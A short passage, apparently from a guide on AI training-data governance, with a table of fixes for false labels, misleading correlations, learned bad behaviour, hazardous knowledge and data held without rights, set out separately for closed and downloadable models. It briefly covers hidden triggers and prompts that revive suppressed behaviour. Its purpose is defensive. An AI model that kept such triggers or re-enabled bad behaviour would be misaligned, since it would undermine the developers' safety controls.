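The 1912 pamphlet is lawful to hold and contains no dangerous knowledge, so it doesn't need deletion or removable parameters. For other material, the choice depends on whether the harm lies in the text itself or in what the model does with it, and on whether outsiders can change the parameters. The treatments below can be enough if tests of the finished model confirm they worked.

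| Problem | Model that only the developer runs | Model that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| False information or wrong labels | Correct the text or label. Lower the weight if the right answer is uncertain. | The same |
| Misleading correlation | Add counterexamples, give rare groups more weight, or penalise reliance on the cue. | The same, with tests on the groups that users are likely to add |
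| Bad behaviour | Use tags, inoculation with varied clean examples, reward shaping or GRAFT. Check inputs for prompts that bring the behaviour back. | Remove the parameters that learned it before release, or delete the examples and train on good ones. A hidden trigger is not enough. |
| Hazardous knowledge | Delete it, or confine it to removable parameters if approved users need it. A secret token can be enough only if the developer protects both the token and the parameters. | Delete it before pretraining. If many labels are missing, use removable parameters from the start of pretraining and remove them before release. |
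| No right to hold the data | Delete the files, after any required report. If the duty covers the model, retrain it without the data or destroy it. | The same, but before release, because nobody can recall the copies |
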